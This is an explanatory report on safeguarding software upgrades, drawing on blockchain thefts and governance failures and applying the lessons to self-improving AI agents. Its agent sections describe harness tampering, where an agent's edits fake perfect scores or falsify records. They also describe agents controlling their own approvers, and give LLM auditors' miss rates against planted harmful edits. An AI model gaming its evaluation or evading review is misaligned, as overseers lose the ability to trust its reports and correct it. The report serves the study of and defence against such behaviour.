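Audius (2022) reports that on 23 July 2022 an attacker changed its voting rules, replaced the guardian's address and gave themselves voting weight equal to 10 trillion tokens. They then passed a proposal that sent them 18.56 million tokens from the community treasury. MusicTech's *Audius was hacked over the weekend for $6m in AUDIO tokens* puts the loss at $6.1 million, although the attacker reportedly sold the tokens for only $1.07 million. The attack took 17 minutes from the first call to the transfer. Audius's governance system normally required votes and time delays, but those rules depended on stored settings that the attacker could overwrite.

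OpenZeppelin (2020) audited Audius's contracts before launch, and Kudelski reviewed some separate changes in October 2021. Neither found the clash, which had been present since Audius deployed the contracts in October 2020. The cause was a faulty proxy design, not a faulty upgrade, but a reviewer could have found it in the same way, by reading both the proxy and the implementation and checking which slots each used.

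### Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain associated with the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge to Ethereum has 22 operators, and at least 70% of them must approve a withdrawal. Three Sigma, an auditing firm, explains how an upgrade removed this requirement by accident. The contract calculates how much voting weight a withdrawal needs:

required weight = 70% × total weight of all operators

Earlier versions of the Ronin bridge fetched the operators' total voting weight from another contract. The new code kept it in the bridge's own storage, and a set-up function called initializeV3 was supposed to record it there. On 6 August 2024 the Ronin team upgraded the bridge from version 2 to version 4 but ran only initializeV4. The stored total stayed at zero, so the approval threshold, set at 70% of that total, was also zero, and a withdrawal needed no operator's approval.

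The first improper withdrawal from the Ronin bridge came 48 minutes after an upgrade. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that automated trading bots took $11.8 million from the bridge, which held more than $850 million. Ronin said a limit on withdrawal size prevented further damage. The people behind the bots were white hats, hackers who look for flaws without meaning to steal. They returned the money, and Ronin paid them a $500,000 reward.

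Ronin said the upgrade had gone through its governance process. Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024) reconstructs the proposal, which bundled several steps, including the call to initializeV4. No step set the operators' weights, so a voter could have checked every step and found each one correct. Three Sigma says Ronin had deployed the contract without an audit. Voters can also approve a mistake in the code itself, as they did with Proposal 62 at the lending service Compound.

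Beosin's test of the repair shows a better way to find this kind of error. In a simulation, the auditors lifted the pause on the bridge and withdrew money with fake credentials. They then ran the proposed repair and tried again, and the withdrawal failed. Running the same test on the original proposal would have revealed the problem even if no one had noticed the missing step.

Verichains' *Security Audit of Ronin Bridge Smart Contracts* (2024) attributed the incident to a faulty deployment script and identified another critical flaw. A user could make several deposits in one transaction and pay for only one. An earlier audit had found this flaw and Ronin had fixed it, but the faulty code had since returned. A reviewer who compares a new version only with the last one may miss a flaw that has returned, unless the project keeps a test for every flaw it has fixed. Beosin found no major problem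 in the contracts, but it had examined a different version of the code.

### Errors that software can find

Storage clashes and unprotected set-up functions follow patterns that software can search for. Liu and colleagues ran such a search on the 583 upgraded proxies in their study, 1.8% of the 32,186 Ethereum proxies whose history they could trace.

The researchers compared where the old and new implementations stored their variables. Their tool flagged 41 cases, and a manual check confirmed 36 upgrades with storage collisions. In one, a contract kept an address and several small settings in a single slot. The upgrade inserted a new setting in the byte that already held another, so the new code misread the stored value. Developers can avoid this by leaving unused variables in place and reserving empty slots for future ones. The true number of collisions may be higher, since the tool obtained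 storage layouts for only 498 of the 973 implementations. A collision puts data at risk, but attackers can't always exploit it.

The researchers tested for initialisation attacks, in which an outsider runs a contract's set-up function, by calling these functions on a copy of the blockchain. The calls succeeded on five proxies and 59 implementation contracts. The proxies are generally the more serious cases because they hold users' data and money.

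Emergency repairs can introduce the same errors. Pike Finance lost about $300,000 to a flaw in April 2024 and upgraded its contract to fix it. The upgrade added code that shifted the storage layout, so the contract behaved as if it had never been set up. Another attacker used this to install a malicious version and took $1.6 million. Nomad had also introduced its flaw while responding to a security problem. A fix needs as much review as any other change, though a team under attack has less time for it.

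Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to search for. Euler Finance lost $200 million in 2023 after adding a faulty function, and Liu and colleagues found no established method for detecting such flaws in upgrades. A reviewer may also have to find one mistake among several unrelated changes, since about 45% of the upgrades in the study had at least five separate purposes.

### Planting harmful edits in an agent's changes

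A self-improving agent can produce a mixed change of this kind in every round, which soon adds up to more code than people can read closely. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested whether language models could review these changes. They define harness tampering as a change that makes an agent appear better without improving its abilities, or that breaks a rule on matters such as access or record-keeping. In one example, two lines in a mostly harmless change replace the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it.

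The definition of tampering depends on how the change alters the code. The agent's intentions and whether it benefited don't matter, so an accidental bug can count as tampering.

The researchers classify each case by the part of the improvement cycle it affects. This can be running a variant, evaluating it, selecting which variants to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds. They also classify it by the requirement it breaks:

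| Requirement | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Valid measurement | A score supports the conclusion that the system draws from it |
| Faithful records | An output or record matches what happened |
| Correct procedure | A calculation or decision follows the rules that govern it |
| Authorised access | Actions and the resources they reach stay within permitted limits |
| Protected material | Files and data that should stay intact do so |
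| Correct attribution | Each item is linked to the right source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required item is present when the system needs it |

Testing an auditor requires changes for which the right answer is known, but real changes aren't labelled. The researchers therefore planted edits in recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. For each change, they recovered all its edits and the earlier version of every affected file. They then gave a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, examples of tampering that people had found in real runs and instructed it to write one to five pairs of edits.

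Each pair consisted of a harmful edit and a harmless edit to the same place in the code, with the same apparent purpose. Only the harmful edit broke one of the seven requirements. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote both, so an auditor could not identify the harmful edit just by recognising machine-written code. People checked the quality of part of the collection.

The auditors had two tasks. In classification (1,765 samples), the auditor received the whole change and the original code, with certain lines marked, and judged whether those lines were tampering. In localisation (1,801 samples), the auditor received the same material with no lines marked and had to list the harmful ones itself. Localisation is closer to real review, where reviewers aren't told which lines to check.

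### How well the auditors did

In the table, "located" is the share of planted harmful edits that the auditor found, and "false alarms" is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged. The cost is an estimate for running the whole localisation test once.

| Auditor | Correct in classification | Located | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
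| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

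Claude Opus 5 had the highest classification accuracy, 90.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. GPT 5.6 Sol located the largest share of harmful edits, 86.7%. Both models wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the harmless edits. Training the small model Qwen raised its localisation rate almost to the level of the best models, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything, so it would save a human reviewer little work.

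Even the best auditors often misdescribed what they had found. GPT 5.6 Sol located the edit and named the broken requirement in 61.3% of cases, and located the edit and named the affected part of the cycle in 49.2%. A human reviewer can therefore use the auditor's output to decide which lines to examine, but should be wary of its explanation.

GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the planted edits and was also one of the auditors, which might have given it an advantage. The matched pairs limit any such advantage, and Claude Opus 5 beat it at classification. It is harder to tell whether machine-written edits resemble the tampering that agents produce in real runs. The planted edits were modelled on real examples, but none came from an agent that had adapted to a particular auditor over many rounds. If an agent's changes survive only when the auditor passes them, the process may favour tampering that the auditor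 can't recognise.

### Tampering in published runs

The researchers also audited the published records of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents change their workspace and shared settings but not their harness. They used GPT 5.6 Luna for all the auditing because it was cheap, and called it once for each iteration, or round of changes.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the final best agent |
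|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, which designs new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Could not be traced |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The table shows how often one model, Luna, reported tampering, and some of its reports may be wrong. In the planted test, Luna missed a quarter of the harmful edits, which would make the rates too low. It also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits, which would make the rates too high, because a single false alarm marks a whole iteration as tampered with. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each one independently with that probability, it would wrongly mark the iteration about 48% of the time.

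That calculation probably overstates the problem, because the planted harmless edits were counterparts to harmful ones, and most ordinary edits should look less suspicious. But larger changes give the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm, so some of the gap between AFlow and HyperAgents could come from the size of their changes. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The results are good evidence that tampering deserves attention in all five systems, but the exact rates and the ranking are much less certain.

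Most findings in HyperAgents (59%) concerned evaluation, while the largest group in the Darwin Gödel Machine (30%) concerned recording, which can include falsified records. HyperAgents' official evaluation stayed fixed, so its evaluation findings presumably concern scoring code within the agents, and they don't show that the published scores were false.

The researchers traced the ancestors of each run's best agent to see whether tampering lasted. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Systems with runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few findings, and some of their final agents had none. Findings have more time to build up in long runs, so this comparison doesn't show that AFlow's design is safer.

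Early tampering can last in the Darwin Gödel Machine partly because its rule for keeping variants doesn't correct a misleading record or a skipped check. If an affected agent later scores well, its descendants inherit the fault along with the useful changes.

### What review adds to signatures and delays

Signatures and delays do not show whether a change is harmful. Ronin's faulty upgrade received the required approvals. Nomad's flaw was in public code for 41 days before the theft, and Audius's for 21 months. That time would have protected users only if someone had found and reported the flaws.

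Evidence from smart contracts suggests that review is best at catching harmful changes before they take effect when reviewers test the complete change against a copy of the live data and try actions that the system should refuse. Such a test could have exposed the errors at Nomad, Audius and Ronin. For an agent's harness, an equivalent test would include giving the evaluation code a wrong answer and checking that it records a failure.

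Unlike a signature check, which rejects every unsigned change, review sometimes misses harmful ones. If an auditor catches 86.7% of harmful edits and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten harmful edits an agent makes over a run is about 24%. Any edit it misses may pass to every later version.

Signers who approve only the version an operator wants to deploy need to compare it with the last version they approved. If they read only the final round of changes, they will miss anything the agent inherited from earlier rounds. Reviewing the whole difference gives them another chance to find an early fault, but they have more code to read.

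## Approval by several key holders

A reviewer's refusal protects users only if nobody can release the change without the reviewer's approval. If one private key is enough to upgrade a contract, a thief who steals it or a hurried developer who holds it can bypass review. Many blockchain projects therefore divide the power to upgrade among several keys. Under m-of-n approval, n people or machines each hold a key, and a change goes ahead once any m of them have signed.

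On Ethereum the usual tool is a multisig, a smart contract that stores the key holders' addresses and the number of signatures required. One holder proposes a transaction, such as an upgrade, and others sign the same data. The contract checks that it has valid signatures from enough different holders, then executes the transaction.

Some projects instead split a single private key into shares. The holders of enough shares can jointly produce one ordinary signature, known as a threshold signature, without any of them seeing the whole key. The blockchain records one signature from one key, so outsiders can't see who took part, as they could with a multisig.

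### The calculation behind m-of-n

Suppose an attacker has the same chance, p, of compromising each key, and that success with one key makes success with the others no more likely. The binomial formula then gives the attacker's chance of getting at least m keys:

chance = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k keys out of n. The rest of each term is the chance that the attacker gets those k keys and no others.

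If each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has about a 2.3% chance of getting the two or more keys needed to control a 2-of-5 multisig. For a 4-of-6 multisig, which requires at least four keys, the chance is about 0.009%, so it looks some 260 times safer.

A high threshold also makes it easier for a project to lock itself out, which matters most in an emergency. If each key holder has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, a 2-of-5 multisig fails to reach its threshold about 0.003% of the time, and a 4-of-6 multisig about 0.22%.

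The protection depends almost entirely on the keys failing independently. Suppose all the signers rely on one interface to see what they are signing, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising it and can then obtain every signature. Together with the separate risk to each key, this brings the chance of a successful attack to 7.1% for 2-of-5 and 5.01% for 4-of-6. Requiring the two extra signatures now reduces the risk by less than a third, compared with a factor of 260 when the keys fail independently.

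### What the stolen approvals had in common

The table applies the formula to six systems that lost money to attackers, again with a 5% risk per key.

| System | Approvals needed | Chance if keys fail independently | What the approvals had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin bridge, 2022 | 5 of 9 | 0.003% | One company could sign with all five keys |
| WazirX, 2024 | 4 of 6 | 0.009% | A misleading display |
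| Radiant Capital, 2024 | 3 of 11 | 1.5% | The same malware |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 of 6 | 0.2% | One supplier's website |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | 2.3% | One campaign of deception |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | Effectively zero (below 1 in 10^90) | Apparently, a flaw in one software library |

The attackers in these thefts never had to defeat each key holder separately and by different means, which shows how m-of-n approval tends to fail. A list of thefts can't show how often it fails, because an attacker who steals one key and gets no further rarely makes the news.

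An attacker stole the money held in Ronin's bridge in March 2022, two years before the faulty upgrade. Sky Mavis, the company behind Axie Infinity, ran four of the nine validators that approved withdrawals. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in 2021. The arrangement ended, but nobody withdrew the permission. After getting into Sky Mavis's systems, the attacker could therefore sign with five keys, the number required to approve a withdrawal.

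WazirX, an Indian crypto exchange, held five of the six keys to its wallet, and Liminal, a custody firm, held the sixth. In July 2024 the signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens and replaced the wallet's code. Each company blamed the other's systems. That October, Radiant Capital, a lending project, lost control of its contracts after malware infected the computers of at least three developers, who had passed an infected file to one another for comment. Their wallet software displayed ordinary transactions while their hardware devices signed malicious ones.

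### Bybit

Four months later, attackers used a similar deception to carry out the largest crypto theft on record. The exchange Bybit kept ether in a multisig wallet from Safe, a widely used supplier, and stored the wallet's keys offline. On 21 February 2025, three of the wallet's six signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. Within 13 blocks, or under three minutes, the attackers had moved assets worth $1.46 billion, according to Curvegrid (2025).

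A Safe wallet is a proxy whose implementation contains the rules for checking signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers replaced that implementation.

1. The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the code of Safe's website. The site kept working normally except when Bybit's signers used it on the cold wallet.
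2. When a signer approved the transfer, the altered site sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet device for signature.
3. The site then restored the details of the original transfer, so the next signer probably saw the expected transaction too.
4. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. The wallet found the signatures valid and ran the attackers' contract by delegatecall, which gave that contract access to the wallet's own storage.
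5. The contract overwrote the stored address of the implementation. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, which let them withdraw everything.

All three signatures were genuine, and the wallet's contract worked as designed. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators soon traced the attack to the supplier instead, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported. Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea, had needed only one computer, which didn't belong to Bybit or any of the signers. The group got into it through social engineering (deceiving a person instead of breaking the software), according to a report cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

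Apart from the website, the signers could check the transaction only on the screens of their own wallet devices. Some hardware wallets can display the fields of a transaction like this one, but others require blind signing, where the holder approves data that the device can't display in full. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers signed blind. Better screens might not have been enough, though, because the most important difference was one field, which had changed from an ordinary call to a delegatecall, and most of the remaining data was unreadable without decoding. Bybit had also made a similar, legitimate delegatecall that January, so even an attentive signer might have approved this one.

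Rivas and colleagues recommend reducing what a wallet can do. A contract limited to transferring ether and tokens could not have run the attackers' code, and its transactions would have been simple enough to display in plain language. They also suggest an automated service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. The service would need to do this before the last signature, because anyone can submit a transaction once it has enough signatures.

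Bybit's Safe wallet required the same three signatures for a routine payment as for replacing its own code. People who approve transfers every week get used to approving them, and the attackers disguised an upgrade as a routine transfer. A separate route for upgrades, with a different form of request, would at least have shown the signers that they were approving something unusual, but only if the payment route could not also change code, as it could in this wallet.

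### Drift

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, held over $400 million in deposits (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). A five-member Security Council controlled its most powerful functions. Any two members could change Drift's administrator, the assets it accepted as security for loans, or its withdrawal limits, and their decisions took effect immediately.

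The attacker who emptied the exchange on 1 April 2026 used a Solana feature called a durable nonce. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after its creation if nobody submits it. A durable nonce replaces the timestamp-like value that causes this expiry with one stored in a special account, so the signed transaction stays valid until someone changes the stored value. People who keep their keys offline use the feature because they can't always sign and submit within 90 seconds. But only whoever controls the nonce account can cancel the signature, so a signer who has made a mistake may be unable to withdraw it.

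BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the preparations for the attack from public blockchain records and Drift's own timeline. By 23 March the attacker had apparently induced two council members to sign transactions whose real effect they didn't understand. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new multisig, which made those signatures useless, but by 30 March the attacker had obtained two new ones.

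BlockSec suggests that the migration may have helped the attack, because signers expect unusual administrative requests while a council is changing. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* describes the configuration after the migration as requiring two of five signatures, with no waiting period. Because the migration changed how Drift approved changes, it deserved at least as much scrutiny as an upgrade to the exchange.

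On 1 April Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later the attacker submitted two prepared transactions, less than two seconds apart. The first created a proposal to hand over the administrator's role and gave it one approval. The second added the other approval and executed the proposal.

As administrator, the attacker made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, inflated its price and loosened the withdrawal limits. The attacker had created the token three weeks earlier and traded it back and forth to give it a price history. The attacker then used it as security to take out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported Drift's first estimate of the loss, about $280 million, while BlockSec counted $285.3 million.

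The attacker stole no keys. Choudhury's *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026) traces the deception to six months of social engineering. Drift initially blamed UNC4736, a North Korean group (Crowell & Moring, *Drift Protocol Exploit*, 2026). In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack to UNC6862, another North Korean group.

Durable nonces also made Drift's multisig easier to defeat, because they kept approvals from expiring. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling each of five signers each week, and needs two approvals. If approvals expire at the end of each week, the attacker has to fool two signers in the same week, and has about a 13% chance of doing so at least once in six weeks. If approvals never expire, the attacker can collect one in the first week and another in the fifth, and the chance rises to about 40%. These figures assume that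 the signers fail independently, which is optimistic when one group is targeting all of them.

Replacing the multisig cancelled the old approvals, so Drift had briefly undone the attacker's work, apparently without knowing it. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke, along with higher thresholds and a forced delay. Solana's developers have since proposed removing durable nonces. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the developers plan to deactivate the feature in 2027, and that exchanges and custodians would have to rethink how they sign offline.

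### A hundred machines with the same flaw

Drift's threshold was low, but requiring many more approvals did not protect Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between blockchains. Molly White, who keeps a public record of crypto failures, reports that Chainflip divided its vault key among 150 validators, needed 100 of them to sign and replaced the key every three days. On 21 November 2026 an attacker signed transactions with the vault keys and took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

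Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a provisional explanation. The attacker registered as a validator the day before, with the minimum stake. The account never joined the active group, but registering was enough for the other validators' machines to accept connections from it. The attacker apparently used those connections to exploit a flaw in a third-party networking library used by the validators' software, which let the attacker run code on the machines and copy their key shares. Chainflip has not yet confirmed every step.

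If the account is right, the attacker still had to collect many shares, but the same method worked on one machine after another. Requiring 120 validators would have delayed the attacker only a little. Replacing the key every three days didn't help either, since the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered. Chainflip introduced new keys that morning, but Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* says the attacker used the old key again three hours later to take the last 10.5 bitcoin.

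Six months earlier, a single validator at THORChain, a similar service, had reconstructed a vault key and taken about $10 million. THORChain traces the theft to three weaknesses in a signing library that all its validators used. The library's maintainers had fixed all three in later versions, but THORChain had kept an older version because each weakness looked minor by itself and nobody had publicly described how to combine them. The attacker's signature was indistinguishable from a proper one because a threshold signature doesn't record who contributed to it.

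THORChain is considering vaults that need two keys, each protected by a different kind of cryptography, so an attacker would have to break two unrelated systems. Two approvals that fail for different reasons may offer more protection than 100 that share a flaw. However, developers would have to maintain both systems, and a fault in either could block legitimate transactions.

### Reviewers with the same controller

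An operator can create approvers for an AI agent's changes much more easily than a blockchain project can recruit key holders. Ten copies of a language model, each with its own name and key, could satisfy a 7-of-10 rule within minutes. The agent whose changes they are supposed to judge could also control all ten copies.

In an example from Zhu and Wang, a modified agent needs outside approval before it can replace its predecessor. Several certifiers approve it, but the same party controls all of them and the agent itself. Zhu and Wang call this self-certification. A check that only counts identifiers would accept the change, because each certifier has a different one.

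The proposed remedy is a registry that links every identity to its "control root", the authority that ultimately governs it. An approval counts only if the approver's control root differs from the proposer's. Aliases, cloned processes and the agent's own descendants don't qualify as independent approvers. Each approval must also name the exact version of the agent, and the agent must not be able to edit the registry.

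A registry like this would have exposed the problem at Ronin, where one company controlled five of nine apparently separate validators. It would also show that the four keys at Lit Protocol have a single control root. But Zhu and Wang assume that the registry's entries are correct, and their prototype uses a fixed list of declared control roots without verifying a caller's identity or signature. If an operator entered two accounts of the same company as separate authorities, self-certification would again be possible.

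Different controllers can still make the same mistakes. Suppose two companies each use the same language model to review an agent's changes. They have different control roots, so the registry would count them as independent, but both reviews will probably miss any error that the model tends to overlook. A passage that misleads one copy of the model, whether by accident or by design, is likely to mislead the other.

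Wang, Zhang and Shao's tests, which planted harmful edits in agents' changes, provide some rough figures. GPT 5.6 Sol missed 13.3% of these edits and Claude Opus 5 missed 15.8%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to pass a change would let through only about 2.1% of the harmful edits. Two copies of GPT 5.6 Sol that always made the same mistakes would still let through 13.3%. Real copies vary somewhat from run to run, so a second copy should catch a little more. How much a second model adds depends on how often the two miss the same edits, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

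The rule can also increase false alarms. Each model wrongly flagged over 9% of the harmless edits. If those errors were also unrelated, at least one model would object to nearly 18% of the harmless edits, and someone would have to deal with the objections. An operator tired of false alarms may be tempted to accept changes that only one model approves, which would undo the benefit because a harmful edit would then need to get past only one model.

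Human approvers can lose their independence in the way Bybit's signers did. An agent that submits a change may also write the summary that explains it, and if all five approvers rely on that summary, the agent controls what they see. They also lose their independence if they all rely on the verdict of one automated reviewer. Independence requires at least some of them to obtain the full change from another source and examine it with other tools. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two approvers who check separately can block a harmful change even if the other three see only the summary. Under a 2-of-5 rule they can't, because any two of the other three can approve it.

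### Two-person rules at AI companies

AI companies have published some rules of this kind for their own staff. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended two-party control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. An engineer who needed access to a critical system would have to ask a colleague and give a reason, and the access would last for a limited time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter security measures and listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among them.

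The 2025 measure mainly defends against theft by making it harder for one employee, or someone using that employee's account, to copy the weights. A second person who authorises access isn't necessarily judging whether new weights would behave well.

In the same month, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and had bypassed the company's code review. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, but did not specify a number of approvers.

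Both companies wrote these rules for employees, who are limited in number and whose identities the company knows. Applying the rules to a self-modifying agent would require deciding whether the agent counts as one of the two parties. If it does, one person's approval is enough to release a change that the agent proposed. A person who can instruct the agent to propose a change could then approve it without anyone else's involvement, which a two-person rule is usually meant to prevent.

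## A fixed delay before a change takes effect

Approvals at Drift took effect immediately, so an attacker with two signatures took control of the exchange in less than two seconds. A timelock gives other people time to catch what the approvers missed. They may be able to stop a bad change, or at least get their money out before it takes effect. But the timelock delays good changes just as long, including urgent repairs.

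### How a timelock works

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes the company's timelock for the Starknet blockchain. An operation, such as an upgrade, is always in one of four states.

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unset | Nobody has scheduled the operation, or someone has cancelled it | A proposer can schedule it |
| Waiting | The timer is running | A canceller can cancel it |
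| Ready | The timer has run out | An executor can run it, or a canceller can still cancel it |
| Done | The operation has run | Nothing |

When a proposer schedules an operation, the contract identifies it by a hash of the exact calls it will make. Nobody can alter those calls during the wait, because different calls would count as a new operation with its own timer.

A cancelled operation returns to the unset state. A proposer can schedule it again, but the timer restarts. The first proposers automatically become cancellers, so a project that wants protection from its own proposers also has to appoint someone else as a canceller. A project can also let anyone act as executor. Approved changes then don't depend on one party to carry them out, but a bad change will probably run as soon as its timer ends.

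Changing the minimum delay requires scheduling the change and waiting out the current delay, like any other operation. If the delay is 48 hours, an attacker who wants to remove it has to announce the removal at least 48 hours ahead.

A newer version for the Sui blockchain, described in OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, fixes each operation's timer when a proposer schedules it, so shortening the delay later doesn't speed up anything already in the queue. It also adds a fifth state, expired, for operations that can no longer run because nobody ran them within a set period after they became ready. In the Ethereum version, a queued operation stays usable indefinitely, much like the signatures that Drift's attacker collected.

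A timelock is also code and can have flaws. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes an earlier version that made an operation's calls before checking that the operation was ready.

### When waiting helps

A delay protects people only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < delay

and only if there is something they can do, which means cancelling the change or leaving before it takes effect.

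Far fewer people need to watch a project's queue if a pending change can be cancelled. Suppose each user checks the queue once a week, at a random moment. With a 48-hour delay, any one user has about a 29% chance of checking in time. If 20 users check independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one does, and one person is enough to alert someone who can cancel the change. If nobody can cancel it, the other users each have to hear the warning and leave.

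An attacker can also make a change harder to notice. In July 2022 someone tried to take the treasury of Yam Finance, worth over $3 million, by submitting a proposal through calls between contracts instead of in the usual way. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the attack began on 7 July and that the project detected it two days later. A 48-hour delay would have been almost over by then. The proposal already had enough votes to count as valid, but Yam's team stopped it before it passed.

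Automated monitoring can cut that time sharply. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a proposal to upgrade two contracts behind hyUSD, a token from the Reserve project, to unverified code. An alert went out as soon as the attacker posted the proposal, and within 24 hours enough holders had mobilised against it that the attacker gave up. Hypernative sells the monitoring service that raised the alert.

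At both Yam and hyUSD, people caught the change while voting was still open, so no timelock was involved. A voting period works partly as a delay because the proposal is already public.

A similar proposal at Bonk DAO in summer 2026 was public for six days, then took about $20 million as soon as voting closed. Hypernative argues that a delay after the vote would probably have prevented the loss. But holders of about 710 million BONK tokens had voted against the proposal, so some people had evidently noticed it. A delay would have helped them only if somebody had the power to cancel the proposal.

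Some projects have delayed changes without giving an independent party the power to cancel them. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, held approved proposals for two days. The contract that counted votes could cancel a queued proposal, but only through the same voting process that had approved it, so an attacker with enough votes to pass a proposal could also have prevented its cancellation.

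In an audit for the lending service Compound, OpenZeppelin (2023) reported that the project had no way to cancel a faulty change queued on a second blockchain, even though anyone could see it waiting. Compound replied that this was by design, because the same proposal had already waited in a timelock on Ethereum, where it could have been cancelled. The second wait still gives users time to withdraw, but nobody can cancel the change if they spot a mistake during that wait.

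### A takeover stopped after the vote

At Venus, a lending service on Binance Smart Chain, a harmful change was caught after it was approved but before it was executed. In September 2021 an anonymous group calling itself Team Bravo proposed to take over the project's development, with 1.9 million of its XVS tokens as funding. The group offered 900,000 of these tokens, worth about $29 million, to people who voted in favour. According to ChainCatcher, the proposal passed on 14 September by 1.29 million votes to 1.19 million.

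Three days later an address belonging to the original developers cancelled it. Tally, a voting platform for DAOs, explains that the voting contract gave its deployers a guardian function, which projects could give up once they trusted their voting process. Venus had not yet done so. It had copied its voting system from Compound, whose founder, Robert Leshner, was surprised that a single address could cancel a vote. "They have that power?" he asked, according to ForkLog's *Venus Project developers cancel vote to regain control of the project* (2021).

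The delay worked at Venus because the threat was easy to recognise. It takes little technical analysis to see the danger in a proposal to give strangers control and a large sum of money, and the close vote meant many people were already paying attention. An honest mistake deep in the code is much harder to notice in time.

### Compound's Proposal 62

Compound rewarded its lenders and borrowers with COMP, its governance token. Each market (the pool for one asset) had a single reward rate for both groups, and in some markets borrowers earned more in rewards than they paid in interest. Proposal 62 replaced the implementation of the Comptroller, the contract that distributed the rewards, to give lenders and borrowers separate rates and fix three known bugs.

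The preparation looked careful. Tyler Loewen, who wrote most of the change, noted in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* that Compound Labs, which had originally built the service, had reviewed the change. Loewen had also added many new tests, and the code had run on a public test network for nearly a month with everything "working as expected". Holders approved the change by 729,781 votes to none.

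Any change at Compound took seven days: two for review, three for voting and two in the timelock, according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance passes proposal to fix COMP distribution bug*. One faulty change went through all three stages without anyone raising an alarm and took effect on 29 September 2021. It let users in certain markets claim far more COMP than they had earned, though their deposits were safe.

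The people trying to fix the problem had to wait as well. Within hours, a developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off reward claims until someone could write a proper fix. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. But some other services claimed COMP automatically whenever their users made a transaction, and those transactions would have failed with claims switched off. Tally reports that some holders voted against the proposal because they thought avoiding this disruption mattered more than protecting the COMP still at risk. Arr00 eventually agreed and cancelled the proposal on 6 October. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without blocking claims, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

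The Comptroller held 280,000 COMP at the time, which at first seemed to limit the loss, but another contract kept sending it more. By mid-October, Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported about 163,000 COMP that users had wrongly claimed and then returned, 130,000 still in the Comptroller, and about 200,000 outstanding. That totals 493,000, so over 200,000 COMP were added to the Comptroller after the upgrade. Tally valued the unreturned tokens at about $60 million.

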